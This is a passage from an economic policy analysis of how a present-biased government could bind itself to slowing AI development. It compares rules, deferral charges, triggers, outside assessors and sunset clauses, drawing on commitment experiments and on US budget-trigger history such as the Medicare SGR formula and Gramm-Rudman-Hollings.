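where P(b) is the probability of each benefit. The table applies this to three levels of danger, before subtracting k. Perfect choice means slowing AI exactly when the long-run view recommends it.

| Danger | Benefit of slowing | Rule | Discretion | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 4 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
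| Moderate | 14 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Severe | 25 | +15 | +15 | +15 |

The condition then becomes 4 × P(moderate) > 6 × P(false alarm) + k. Suppose the danger is usually real, with chances of 0.1 for a false alarm, 0.6 for a moderate danger and 0.3 for a severe one. The rule yields 6.3 on average, discretion 4.5 and perfect choice 6.9, so the rule is worthwhile if its cost, k, is less than 1.8. If false alarms are common, with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rule yields 1.2 and discretion 3.0, so the rule is worse even if k is zero.

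The chance of a severe danger does not appear in the condition, because this planner slows AI in response to a severe danger even without a rule. The worst scenarios are therefore a weak argument for a binding rule, unless the government is so biased that it would defer even then, as it would with a β below 0.4. If β were 0.3 and false alarms were common, discretion would yield 0 and the rule's 1.2 would look better. With a β of 0.8, the planner would slow AI for a moderate danger by itself, and the rule could only do harm.

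Discretion is also valuable only if the planner learns something before it decides. Suppose it still knows only the original chances when the day comes. When the danger is usually real, the average benefit of slowing down is 16.3, which the planner counts as 9.8, so it always defers. When false alarms are common, the average benefit is only 11.2, so it defers then too. Discretion yields nothing in either case, and the rule is better in both. A government that expects to know no more at the threshold than it does today therefore gives up little by binding itself.

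### A charge for deferring

A deferral charge lets the planner put off the slowdown for a fee. If the planner must pay f immediately, it defers only when the benefit is below (c − f)/β. Setting f at (1 − β)c lowers that cutoff to c, the same as under the long-run view. In the example the charge is 4. The planner slows AI for a moderate danger because doing so feels like a loss of only 1.6, but it pays to defer for a false alarm because slowing down would feel like a loss of 7.6.

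Such charges can look free in textbook examples because the person never has to pay them. Collins, in *Commitment*, describes a smoker with a β of 0.5 who values a month of smoking at 5 and the later health benefit of abstaining at 8. She would smoke, because she counts the health benefit as 4. If she stakes 5 on abstaining and would lose it later, smoking is worth only 2.5 to her, so she abstains and keeps the stake. She knows in advance that abstaining is right, but a government that may face a false alarm will sometimes be right to defer, and then it has to pay the charge.

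The result therefore depends on whether the charge is wasted or goes to someone else. If it is wasted, for example on months of compulsory hearings and reports that serve no other purpose, the charge of 4 yields 6.5 when the danger is usually real, slightly more than the rule. When false alarms are common, it yields 2.2, which is better than the rule but worse than discretion. If someone else gains what the planner loses, the charge causes no overall loss and achieves the perfect-choice figures of 6.9 and 4.2 in the two cases.

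It is hard to penalize a government through a true transfer. A fine paid into its own treasury does not hurt it, and a fine paid from its budget may hurt taxpayers more than ministers. Public embarrassment may come closer, since the opposition gains some of what the government loses. Amador and colleagues exclude transfers between people with different needs, partly because they are often unavailable, so their results concern only restrictions and waste.

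The charge also has to come promptly. If the planner pays it one period later, they count it at 0.6 of its value, so it must rise from 4 to about 6.7 to have the same effect. If this larger charge is wasted, it yields 6.2 when the danger is usually real, slightly less than the rule does, and only 0.9 when false alarms are common.

A charge of 4 works for every possible benefit, but a smaller one is enough for the three dangers in the example. At 1.6, the planner barely prefers to slow AI for a moderate danger. Even if the charge is wasted, it yields 6.7 when the danger is usually real and 3.4 when false alarms are common, more than discretion yields in either case.

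Amador and colleagues originally concluded that the best arrangement never wastes money if there are only two levels of need, and never imposes waste on the people with the greatest need if levels vary continuously. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) showed that both claims were wrong. An earlier version of the paper discusses the penalties banks charge for withdrawing savings early. Many savers withdraw anyway, often because they need the cash urgently, and the penalties can still be part of the best contract. By the same reasoning, a government that pays its charge and defers its pause has not necessarily failed, since it may have faced a false alarm.

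### When the estimate of the bias is wrong

Whoever sets the charge has to estimate β, and nobody has a reliable estimate for a government. If the estimate is β_e, the charge is (1 − β_e)c, and the planner slows AI only if the benefit is at least c × β_e/β. If the estimate is a quarter too high, the benefit of slowing down must exceed the cost by at least a quarter before the planner acts.

If β is really 0.6 but is estimated at 0.9, the charge is 1, and the planner pays it and defers even when the danger is moderate. When the danger is usually real and the charge is wasted, this arrangement yields 3.8, less than the 4.5 without a charge. If β is instead estimated at 0.2, the charge is 8, and the planner avoids paying it by slowing AI even for a false alarm, exactly as under the rule.

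In the example, any estimate of β between about 0.24 and 0.84 leads to the right choice for all three dangers, because the benefits of slowing AI differ widely between them. If the benefit could take any value, an estimate of 0.5 would make the planner slow AI for benefits between 8.3 and 10, which are too small to justify it, and an estimate of 0.7 would make it defer for benefits between 10 and 11.7, which are large enough to justify slowing. A charge that is only just large enough also fails if β is slightly lower than expected. If β were 0.55 instead of 0.6, the planner would pay the charge of 1.6 and defer when the danger is moderate.

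A planner that sets its own charge is likely to set it too low, because it underestimates its bias. With the average β of 0.365 and β̂ of 0.795 from the Indian study of high blood pressure, a planner would choose a charge of about 2 and would slow AI only for a benefit above about 21.8. It would still defer when the danger is moderate, but it would slow AI when the danger is severe, which it would not do without the charge. When the danger is usually real, even this low charge therefore yields 3.1 instead of nothing. Whether such a planner would ask for a charge at all depends on how much of its bias it foresees.

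### Triggers, outside assessors and sunset clauses

When false alarms are common, the rule does badly because only the planner knows which alarms are false. Amador and colleagues note that if an outsider could observe and verify a person's need, a contract could depend on it and the trade-off between commitment and flexibility would disappear. Triggers and assessors are meant to provide some of that verification.

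With a trigger, the rule applies only if an agreed test indicates danger, and otherwise the planner keeps its discretion. Suppose the test goes off in 90 percent of real dangers and 20 percent of false alarms. The rule now yields 6.5 when the danger is usually real and 3.5 when false alarms are common, so it beats discretion in both situations if the test is cheap. The condition becomes

4 × 0.9 × P(moderate) > 6 × 0.2 × P(false alarm) + k

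The quality of the test matters most when false alarms are common. If the test went off in more than 36 percent of cases where there was no danger, discretion would again be better than a binding commitment, even if the commitment cost nothing.

An outside assessor can check the danger case by case. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, model a decision-maker who knows more than the person setting the rules but is biased towards doing too much of something, such as spending. A costly audit can reveal what the decision-maker knows. If audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause, which lets the decision-maker act freely up to the limit and ask for an audit to go beyond it. When audits are more expensive, it may be better to audit only intermediate actions. For AI, a government might be free to defer a slowdown by up to three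 months but need an assessor to confirm that the alarm was false before deferring for longer.

In the example, suppose the rule requires a slowdown unless an accurate assessor confirms that the alarm is false, and each audit costs 1. The planner requests an audit only when the alarm is false, because an audit of a real danger would not lift the requirement. This arrangement yields 6.8 when the danger is usually real and 3.7 when false alarms are common. In the second case, it is better than discretion as long as an audit costs less than 2.4. Unlike a charge, it does not require an estimate of β.

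Assessors make mistakes, and a biased government can benefit from them. If the assessor wrongly dismissed one moderate danger in five, asking for an audit would gain the government 0.32 on average (a fifth of the 1.6 it would lose by slowing down). It would therefore ask every time unless each audit imposed a loss of more than 0.32. The arrangement also fails if the government chooses an assessor who shares its bias, so it matters which institution makes the appointment.

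A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the government renews it, which limits the damage from a false alarm. In a study of budget rules for a present-biased government, Halac and Yared point out that a constitution cannot cover every contingency, so some discretion may be best. In their model, economic shocks also persist from one period to the next, as the danger from AI probably would.

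Suppose the danger lasts for two periods, and a slowdown has the same benefit and a cost of 10 in each. A rule with a sunset clause requires a slowdown in the first period, during which the government learns how great the danger is. The table compares the total value of four arrangements over both periods.

| Arrangement | Danger usually real | False alarms common |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion in both periods | 9.0 | 6.0 |
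| Rule in both periods | 12.6 | 2.4 |
| Rule, with renewal decided on the day | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Rule, with renewal decided one period early | 13.2 | 5.4 |

The timing of the renewal decision makes a large difference. If the government decides when the second period begins, it ends a slowdown that a moderate danger would justify. If it decides one period earlier, β cancels out, so it renews the slowdown for any real danger and lets it lapse after a false alarm. Deciding early is the best of the four arrangements when the danger is usually real. When false alarms are common, discretion is still slightly better because the rule's first period causes large losses.

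The early decision has to be final, because the government would otherwise reverse it on the day. In effect, it is a shorter commitment made with better information. The advantage also disappears if the evidence arrives after the early vote, because the government then votes knowing no more than it did when it passed the rule.

### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

A slowdown might also reduce a real danger by less than people hoped. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, yet a regulator may have to commit before finding out. Gan examined this problem in two November 2026 papers, using the same 18-month scenario of AI development. As before, the main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates.

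In the scenario behind the earlier comparison of pauses, Gan's regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling of about 5 percent and that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months late. The delay is limited because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all of the laboratory's compute, that takes at least 17.2 months, and only 30 months are available.

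Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Under the policy described earlier, which puts safety research first, both are kept if research is at least 69 percent as productive. Between 57 and 69 percent, it is unknown whether both can be kept. At 69 percent, the policy results in the 8 percent chance of catastrophe (compared with 75 percent at full speed) and the 13 percent loss of five-year services reported earlier.

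Part of that loss comes from not knowing how productive safety research is. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as the scenario assumes, the policy of the same kind that loses the fewest services would start with 7.5 months of safety research instead of 12 and lose only 4.1 percent. That policy would leave an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, while the 12-month one would leave 2 percent if research were that productive. Some of the extra loss therefore brings additional safety, as well as protection in case research is less productive than assumed.

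A laboratory that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policy produces lower figures because it keeps the danger far below the ceiling most of the time. A government that committed only to a monthly ceiling, and let a company stay at that ceiling throughout, could keep its promise and achieve very little.

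Committing to fixed shares of compute has a different weakness. The dates of AI advances are known in advance, but the risk depends on whether safety research works. Gan tested a rule that gives safety research a quarter of the compute and slows the development of stronger models by up to a year. If safety research produced nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer operating dangerous models without learning how to make them safer. A ceiling can also increase the risk. When Gan tested one on ten versions of how safety research might work, its effect on the chance of catastrophe ranged from a rise of 24 percentage points to a fall of 74. Under the ceiling, development would finish 25 months late if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months late if it were a quarter as productive.

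Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, chooses the arrangement with the smallest maximum regret instead of guaranteeing a result. Regret is the gap between what an arrangement yields and what the best available one would have yielded in the same circumstances. Suppose the planner in the running example does not know whether false alarms are common and can choose a rule, discretion or a wasted charge of 4. The rule falls short of the best choice by at most 1.8, discretion by at most 2.0 and the charge by at most 0.8. The planner therefore chooses the charge, without having to estimate how likely each situation is.

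Gan's regulator considers 13 possibilities for how safety research might work and must divide compute in constant shares among safety research, stronger models and customers. It limits customers' loss of service during the 18 months to 11.5 percent, and it also limits how late any advance can arrive. In ten of the 13 possibilities, the chance of catastrophe under the chosen rule is within 0.15 percentage points of the chance under the best constant rule for that possibility. Committing early sacrifices almost nothing in these cases, because the loss of service and the timing of advances do not depend on how productive safety research is, and nearly the same rule is best however productive it is.

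The exceptions are cases in which safety research also makes AI more capable. Stronger models then arrive sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator that knew this could justify more safety research. A regulator that doesn't know it faces a chance of catastrophe as much as 5.9 percentage points higher. Learning whether safety research has this side effect would eliminate this added risk, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all. These results assume that customers can use all the compute freed when development ends. Before committing, a government might therefore start by collecting evidence on the side effects of safety research.

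Gan measures the chosen rule's small regret only against other rules that never change. If the regulator knew how safety research worked, the best constant rule would still leave a 57.7 percent chance of catastrophe, while a rule that concentrated safety research early would leave 51 percent. The chosen rule's regret would also be low if AI remained dangerous after the 18 months, even though the rule would leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, because no other constant rule would do much better.

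Both papers assume that the regulator has no present bias and that the laboratory obeys, so their figures leave out the main benefit of a binding rule, preventing deferral. They also leave out how hard the rule would be to keep. Under the policy that loses 13 percent of five-year services, customers receive nothing for 30 months. In each of those months, a present-biased regulator could restore some services immediately by accepting more danger later.

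An outside assessor would also struggle to check whether a company was following a rule about compute. Gan notes that Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and based its estimate that about 6 percent of research compute goes to safety on one week of approximate labels. The White House accord requires auditors but sets no share for safety research. Companies would need to keep much better records before a government could enforce such a commitment.

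## Would a planner who half-foresees the pattern ask to be bound?

A rule or a charge can help a planner only if the planner agrees to it, and a planner that underestimates its own bias sees less need to agree. Most real governments probably fall between the naive and the sophisticated planner, so the partially naive planner is the most important case.

### Expecting one deferral and making them all

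A government can begin the slowdown at any threshold, at a cost of 10, and loses 2 for each threshold it passes. The planner's true β is 0.6, but it expects its successor's to be 0.8.

The planner first works out how long its successor would wait. Waiting for one threshold would feel to the successor like a loss of 0.8 × (10 + 2) = 9.6, which is less than the loss of 10 from acting at once, so the successor would wait. Waiting for two would feel like a loss of 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, so the successor would act instead. The planner concludes that its successor will tolerate only one deferral and the slowdown will begin within two thresholds even if the planner does nothing today.

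The planner then decides with its true β. A delay of two thresholds feels like a loss of 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so it waits. It would have accepted a delay of three. If it expects to act at the second threshold, the fourth and so on, it is surprised at the second, where it compares 10 with 8.4 again, waits, and expects to act at the fourth.

O'Donoghue and Rabin turn this into a general rule. A person puts a task off forever if the delay she expects her future self to tolerate, plus one period, is no longer than the delay she tolerates herself. Here the planner expects its successor to tolerate one deferral but tolerates three itself, so it defers forever. It would avoid this only if its β̂ were below 0.625, because it would then expect its successor to tolerate three deferrals too. A planner with a β̂ of 0.61 therefore begins the slowdown by the fourth threshold, as the sophisticated one does.

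O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in any given setting, someone close enough to full sophistication escapes in this way. But for any underestimate of present bias, however small, some setting still leads to endless delay. For the planner with a β̂ of 0.61, a loss of 6.5 per threshold is enough to cause it. The planner expects its successor to act at once, because 0.61 × 16.5 is just over 10, but it waits itself, because 0.6 × 16.5 is 9.9. After ten thresholds it has lost 65 to avoid a cost of 10, because it overestimated its own β by 0.01.

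According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, a person who gives in to present bias once can lose at most (1 − β)/β times the cost of the task, or about 6.7 in the running example. The sophisticated planner loses at most 6 by waiting. The partially naive planner's loss passes the 6.7 limit at its fourth deferral, and it keeps deferring.

### What each planner would pay

A shopper in an example by Collins wants to save for a jacket over three months but has a β of 0.5. Left to herself, she would spend the money in the second month. A shop offers to reserve the jacket for a deposit and a small fee. If she is sophisticated, she gladly pays the fee and would pay up to 2.5 times as much, but if she is naive, she expects to save anyway and sees the fee as a waste.

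The same reasoning gives how much each planner would give up, before the first threshold, for a device that forced the slowdown to begin there. The amounts below are calculated from the long-run view.

| Planner | Deferrals it expects | Most it would pay | What happens without the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (β̂ = 1) | None | 0 | Never slows down |
| Partially naive (β̂ = 0.8) | At most 1 | 2 | Never slows down |
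| Sophisticated (β̂ = 0.6) | At most 3 | 6 | Slows down by the fourth threshold |

If ten thresholds pass without a slowdown, the first two planners have lost 20 instead of 10, so the device would have been worth at least 10 to them, and more if further thresholds lie ahead. It would have been worth at most 6 to the sophisticated planner, which would have given up the most to get it.

If the price is due immediately, all these figures shrink further, because the planner counts the later benefit at 0.6 of its value. The sophisticated planner would then pay at most 3.6 and the partially naive one at most 1.2. A device that takes effect today is a slowdown today, which the planner has just declined. But a partially naive planner that defers today might still pay up to 1.2 to bind its successor at the next threshold.

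### Who buys commitments, and why

Economists have tested the demand for commitment mostly by offering it to savers, smokers and gym members. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered people in the Philippines a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings target they chose. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, reports that 28 percent accepted and that savings rose by 81 percent on average. But half of the clients deposited nothing after opening the account, and only six of the 62 who had set a target amount reached it within a year.

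Outside experiments, people rarely pay to restrict themselves. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, offers an explanation that does not assume they are unbiased. He models someone with a β of 0.7 who must do an hour-long task. The task costs her $20 on average, but the cost varies from day to day, and she loses $5 for each day she delays. The ratio of loss to cost is close to that in the running example. Even if she is sophisticated and the commitment is free, she prefers not to commit, because a fixed deadline might fall on a day when her time is especially valuable.

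Even where commitment is attractive, a little naivety or a small price can remove the demand for it. Raising β̂ to 0.85 narrows the range of cases in which a person wants a deadline, and a price of $5 nearly eliminates that range even for a sophisticated person. Laibson concludes that demand for commitment is a special case. Biased people may lose too little from delay to bother, or may not see how much they will lose, and all of them see the value of flexibility. The first reason applies less to AI if the danger is great, but the other two apply to governments as much as to households.

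A government that declines to bind itself may therefore be as biased as one that agrees. Some people also accept commitments without having any self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited the gym at least a set number of times in four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so in theory only someone who wants to put pressure on herself should take it. When the target was 8 visits, 64 percent took it, compared with 49 percent for 12 visits and 32 percent for 16.

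The researchers then offered the opposite contracts, which paid only if the person stayed below the same number of visits, and between 27 and 34 percent accepted. About half of the people who committed to going more also committed to going less, which makes little sense as a way of managing their own bias. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudge complicated offers, and others like to say yes or feel that they should. Random errors alone can inflate demand. If 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly, 14 percent will sign it.

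The researchers measured bias separately, using participants' forecasts, their actual visits and what they would pay for a reward per visit. The average β was 0.55 and the average β̂ was 0.84, and neither was closely related to who accepted a commitment. People randomly assigned to the 12-visit offer did go 3.5 more times than they would have otherwise. But many who chose a contract missed its target and lost the $80, and others put off their visits and then crammed them in at the end. The researchers estimate that signing up left people $8 to $19 worse off on average. A payment for each visit, offered to everyone, would have done more good for the same rise in attendance.

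### Commitments that are too weak

John's own experiment shows how a commitment device can fail even when people choose its terms. She worked with a rural bank in the southern Philippines and 913 people on low incomes who all had a large expense coming up. Half of them could open an account that required fixed deposits every week or two. These clients set their own penalty when they signed up, and paid it to charity if they fell three instalments behind. A quarter could open an account like the one Ashraf, Karlan and Yin had tested, and the rest received only a savings plan and an ordinary account.

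Of the people offered the instalment account, 27 percent opened one. By the date of each person's goal, the offer had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos (about $10), roughly three times the effect of the other restricted account. But 55 percent of those who opened an instalment account defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of those who defaulted did so immediately after opening the account.

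John argues that bad luck alone would not explain why so many people stopped right away while others finished the whole plan. She thinks many clients chose penalties too small to overcome their bias. People who seemed more aware of their bias were less likely to sign up, and those who did sign up chose larger penalties and defaulted less. Her measure of awareness is indirect, and she offers this explanation only as a possibility.

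The theory behind it also applies to the deferral charge. Suppose the planner with a β̂ of 0.8 can set a charge that it must pay immediately each time it defers. It thinks a charge of 0.4 is enough, because it expects its successor to compare 10 with 0.4 + 9.6. It doesn't want a higher charge, since it may someday have a good reason to defer. But its true β is 0.6, so waiting feels like a loss of only 0.4 + 7.2 = 7.6. It pays the charge and defers, and does the same at the next threshold. The charge would have to be at least 2.8 to work.

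| Charge for each deferral | What the planner does | Total loss over ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Defers every time | 20 |
| 0.4 | Defers every time | 24 |
| 2 | Defers every time | 40 |
| 2.7 | Defers every time | 47 |
| 3 | Slows down at the first threshold | 10 |

A larger charge does more harm, until it is large enough to work and the planner never has to pay it. John reaches the same conclusion about minimum penalties. If a bank or regulator requires a larger penalty that is still too low to work, partly naive people end up worse off, unless the larger penalty deters them from signing.

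A weak charge can even cause delay. The planner with a β̂ of 0.61 would begin the slowdown by the fourth threshold without any device. If it adopts a charge of 2.7, just above what it thinks it needs, it becomes sure that its successor will act next time. It therefore waits, because 2.7 + 7.2 is still below 10. Every later planner reasons the same way, and the slowdown never begins. The charge removed the fear of a long delay, which was the only thing that would have made this planner act.

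Others may also profit when a commitment device fails. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, show how a firm can sell a naive customer a contract with a patient option that she expects to choose and a tempting one that she will actually choose. In their three-period example, the customer has a β of 0.5 and the firm keeps about a third of her income. An AI company could similarly offer a government a generous pause agreement with an option to postpone, knowing better than the government itself how often it would postpone.

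In Gottlieb and Zhang's model, the harm from contracts about spending fades as the contract gets longer, provided that customers can deal with only one firm. The harm from contracts about effort does not fade, because the person keeps postponing some of the work to the next period. A slowdown resembles effort more than spending, since the burden comes first.

### From savers to governments

None of these experiments involved a government, and governments differ from savers in ways that could raise or lower their demand for commitment. Laibson counts only "pure" commitments, which give the person making them no other advantage. A government's commitments are rarely pure. A party that expects to lose office may bind its successors because it distrusts its rivals, as in Harstad and Kessler's model of turnover, and a company may support a binding rule because the rule would hurt its competitors.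 Governments might therefore accept more commitment than individuals do without being more aware of their own bias.

Governments may also agree to a pause for the reasons Carrera and colleagues found at the gym, since a minister at an international summit is under pressure to sign. One could check whether the same government also makes opposite promises, such as assuring companies that it will never halt a training run. If it does, its signature on a pause is weak evidence that it wants to be bound.

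The evidence on weak penalties seems more likely to carry over, because it depends on who sets the terms. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk little beyond embarrassment. John treats embarrassment as a real penalty, but nobody knows whether it is large enough to matter to a company with billions at stake. In her review of earlier experiments, fewer than half of participants typically followed through. In the one exception she singles out, the stakes were large, someone else set them, and participants chose cautious targets. For a slowdown, this suggests that a legislature or an outside body should set the penalty, and that the government should promise a modest slowdown it can deliver. An outsider can also misjudge β, but it has no reason to overestimate the planner's self-control.

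### Could officials learn to expect their own delays?

A government could keep a public tally of the slowdowns it has put off, or publish a forecast of whether it will begin the next one. Carrera and colleagues tested similar measures on gym members. Before offering the contracts, they showed some participants a graph of their own visits over the past twenty weeks. The graph had no effect on their forecasts. In a later version, participants also estimated their average attendance from the graph and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their future visits by one a week. The average β̂ fell from 0.86 to 0.78, still far above the true β.

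A tally of past deferrals may therefore do little unless officials must draw a conclusion from it and can see that other governments made the same mistake. Climate policy already has outside checks of this kind in Germany's expert council and Britain's Climate Change Committee, though the German council and government still disagreed about the forecast.

Better self-knowledge would not always lead a planner to ask for the right device. In the running example, when β̂ falls from 0.86 to 0.78, the most the planner would give up for a binding rule rises from nothing to 2. Without a rule, it would still defer forever. If it set its own charge, it would now choose about 0.64, where before it saw no need for one, and would pay that charge at every threshold. At the gym, people's greater awareness of their bias reduced their demand for commitments, as Carrera and colleagues had predicted. When costs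 are uncertain, people who know they are biased also know that they may fail and lose their money.

Carrera and colleagues did not pay participants for accurate forecasts, because someone who knows she is biased could forecast high to put pressure on herself. A minister who would suffer for missing a published forecast might do the same, which would make the forecast a target and a weak commitment device. Forecasts by civil servants or outside experts would avoid some of this problem, though ministers might ignore them.

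John gives another reason to expect slow learning. A person may know from experience that she cannot save unaided, but not know how she will behave under a penalty. A government that had deferred several slowdowns would be in the same position when it set its first penalty, and would probably set it too low.

A planner may not need to understand its own bias to adopt useful restrictions. Laibson (2018) argues in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* that people can end up with such restrictions by joining organisations whose members have done well in the past, without knowing why the restrictions help. A government could copy an arrangement because it worked elsewhere. No country has yet kept to a scheduled AI slowdown, so the government would have to copy other kinds of policy.

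## Which domestic institutions can hold a government to a slowdown?

In most democracies, each new parliament has the same lawmaking power as the one before, so it can repeal any ordinary law its predecessor passed. This is valuable because it lets voters correct an earlier majority's mistakes, but it also means that a law requiring a slowdown lasts only as long as later majorities keep it.

A parliament can still make its law hard to repeal. Suppose the law imposes a charge of f for deferral, and repealing it carries a political penalty of r. A government that wants to defer will choose the smaller of the two, so that is the effective charge. In the running example, a charge must be at least 1.6 to prevent deferral when the danger is moderate. A law with a charge of 4 and a repeal penalty of 0.5 would therefore not stop the government from deferring.

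Constitutions raise r because amending them usually takes more than a simple majority, and Germany's climate ruling shows that a court can then enforce them. But they are a poor place for AI thresholds, which would need frequent revision. It is therefore useful to ask of any commitment device who can undo it, what they would lose by undoing it, and whether it separates false alarms from real dangers.

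### An agency that worries more than the government

A government can hand the decision to people with different priorities. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than the society does. Inflation is then lower, but employment varies too much when large supply shocks hit, so the best banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation. Rogoff was addressing the kind of time inconsistency in the flood-plain example, not present bias, but the remedy can work for both.

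Suppose an AI agency has the government's β of 0.6 but multiplies the benefit of a slowdown, b, by w. It slows AI when 0.6 × w × b is at least 10. With a w of 1, it behaves like the government and defers when the danger is moderate. With a w between about 1.2 and 4.2, it makes the right choice in all three cases from the earlier example, where the benefits were 4, 14 and 25. With a w of 5, it slows AI even for a false alarm and does no better than a rigid rule.

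The agency may not need unusual priorities. If a government's bias comes from elections, as in Harstad and Kessler's model, officials who do not run for office should be less biased. But if the agency hires mostly from AI companies and its staff hope to return to them, its w could be below 1.

To halt training, an agency would need the legal power to order it, advance notice of large training runs, access to test results and computing records, and staff who can interpret them. It would also need stated criteria for lifting the halt. Britain's Climate Change Committee has expertise but can only advise. New York is setting up an office to administer its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but the office mainly collects information, so it can object to missing paperwork more easily than to a dangerous model. The Act requires large developers to send the office regular summaries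 of the risks from using their own models internally. It also bars them from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs.

A government that dislikes an agency's decisions can weaken it without abolishing it, by leaving posts empty, cutting the budget or appointing a head who gives safety less weight. If the new head has a w of 1, the agency defers whenever the government would, and nobody has to announce that a slowdown is cancelled. That makes r small even if a formal repeal would be difficult. Long, staggered terms would slow this down. So would a company levy like the one in New York, which keeps that state's office from depending entirely on the annual budget. The legislature could still change the levy, though, and the office reports to the state's superintendent of financial services.

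### The Medicare cuts that Congress kept overriding

A trigger goes further by imposing the cost automatically unless legislators intervene. In 1997 Congress adopted one, the Sustainable Growth Rate formula, for doctors' fees under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. If spending exceeded a target, the formula cut later fees to recover the excess.

Medicare spending on physicians first exceeded its target in 2002, and Congress let a 4.8 percent cut in physician fees take effect. It then passed 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 to override further cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). The overrides lasted from one month to two years. Three times Congress let one expire before passing the next, and the third time it restored the higher fees retroactively.

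The formula treated each skipped cut as a debt. Because it could not lower fees by more than 7 percent a year, the debt eventually grew so large that recovering it would have taken more than a decade. From 2006, Congress specified that fees after each override should be calculated as if the override had never happened, so the whole accumulated cut came due when the override ended. The cuts due were 27.4 percent in 2012, 26.5 percent in 2013 and 20.1 percent in 2014.

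A rule that adds skipped cuts to later ones can make each cut harder to accept than the last. Suppose an AI law required companies to make up for any slowdown they skipped, raising the cost of the next one from 10 to 13 while its later benefit stayed at 14. A government with a β of 0.6 would value that slowdown at −13 + 8.4 = −4.6, so the charge for skipping it would have to rise from 1.6 to 4.6 to make the government act. If the government skipped that slowdown too and the cost reached 16, even a government without present bias would refuse, because the cost would exceed the benefit.

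The formula was also expensive to repeal on paper. The Congressional Budget Office has to assume that current law will take effect, so its forecasts included savings from the scheduled cuts and counted repeal as new spending. In February 2013 it estimated that freezing fees would cost $14 billion in the first year and $138 billion over ten years. Congress could therefore postpone the cuts for a year at about a tenth of the recorded cost of repeal. Slower spending on doctors' services had already halved the ten-year estimate from $273 billion in July 2012, which made repeal easier. In April 2015 the Senate voted 92–8 to abolish the formula and avert a 21.2 percent cut (Backer 2015, *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts*).

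Present bias may not be the main reason for the overrides. Brookings' *Three cheers for logrolling* (2015) calls the cuts devastating and says most observers understood that Congress would never make them. If so, Congress wasn't naive, and many of the overrides may have been right. The formula compared spending with a target and did not account for harm to patients, so it could not screen out unwarranted cuts.

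### The deficit targets that moved

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 required the federal deficit to fall from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded a year's limit by more than $10 billion, automatic cuts called a sequester would fall half on defence and half on other programmes. This worked like a deferral charge, since Congress could either choose its own savings or accept indiscriminate ones. Phil Gramm, one of the three senators the act was named after, later testified that the goal had been to force a compromise by threatening a sequester, never to trigger one.

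The threat of automatic cuts began to weaken in July 1986, when the Supreme Court struck down the trigger because it relied on the Comptroller General, a legislative official, to tell the president what to cut. A budget analyst told the Los Angeles Times that the ruling "changed everything" (*Balanced Budget Proves Elusive*). In 1987 Congress gave the job to the White House budget office and relaxed the targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011).

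| Fiscal year | Deficit limit in the 1985 law ($ billion) | Deficit limit in the 1987 law ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 108 | 144 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 |
| 1992 | – | 28 |
| 1993 | – | 0 |

The deficit limits Congress set in 1985 fell by $36 billion each year after 1987. Under the 1987 law, the limit fell by only $8 billion in 1989 and then by $36 billion in each of the next three years. Congress made the near-term cuts smaller and kept the later ones large, as a present-biased planner would. But it had also learned that reducing the deficit was harder than expected, which would justify some delay even without present bias.

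Congress and the administration could also meet a target without saving much. The budget agencies estimated the deficit in August and kept the same economic assumptions in October, so the government could move spending outside the measured period or sell assets for a one-time gain. An AI trigger would invite similar manoeuvres, such as splitting a training run to stay below a compute limit.

By October 1990 the projected deficit for 1991 was $147.3 billion, against a limit of $64 billion. The law required cuts of 34.7 percent in defence and 31.6 percent in other non-exempt programmes. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a five-year, $500 billion plan to reduce the deficit, and Congress replaced the old system. The threat of automatic cuts produced the compromise Gramm wanted, but only once the cuts were too severe to carry out. The only significant sequester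 in the law's first quarter century came in 1986, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*.

The law handled false alarms better than the Medicare formula did. Congress could suspend it in wartime or in a recession, which the law defined by published growth figures and forecasts. An AI law could have a similar escape clause tied to test results, if someone other than the companies ran the tests.

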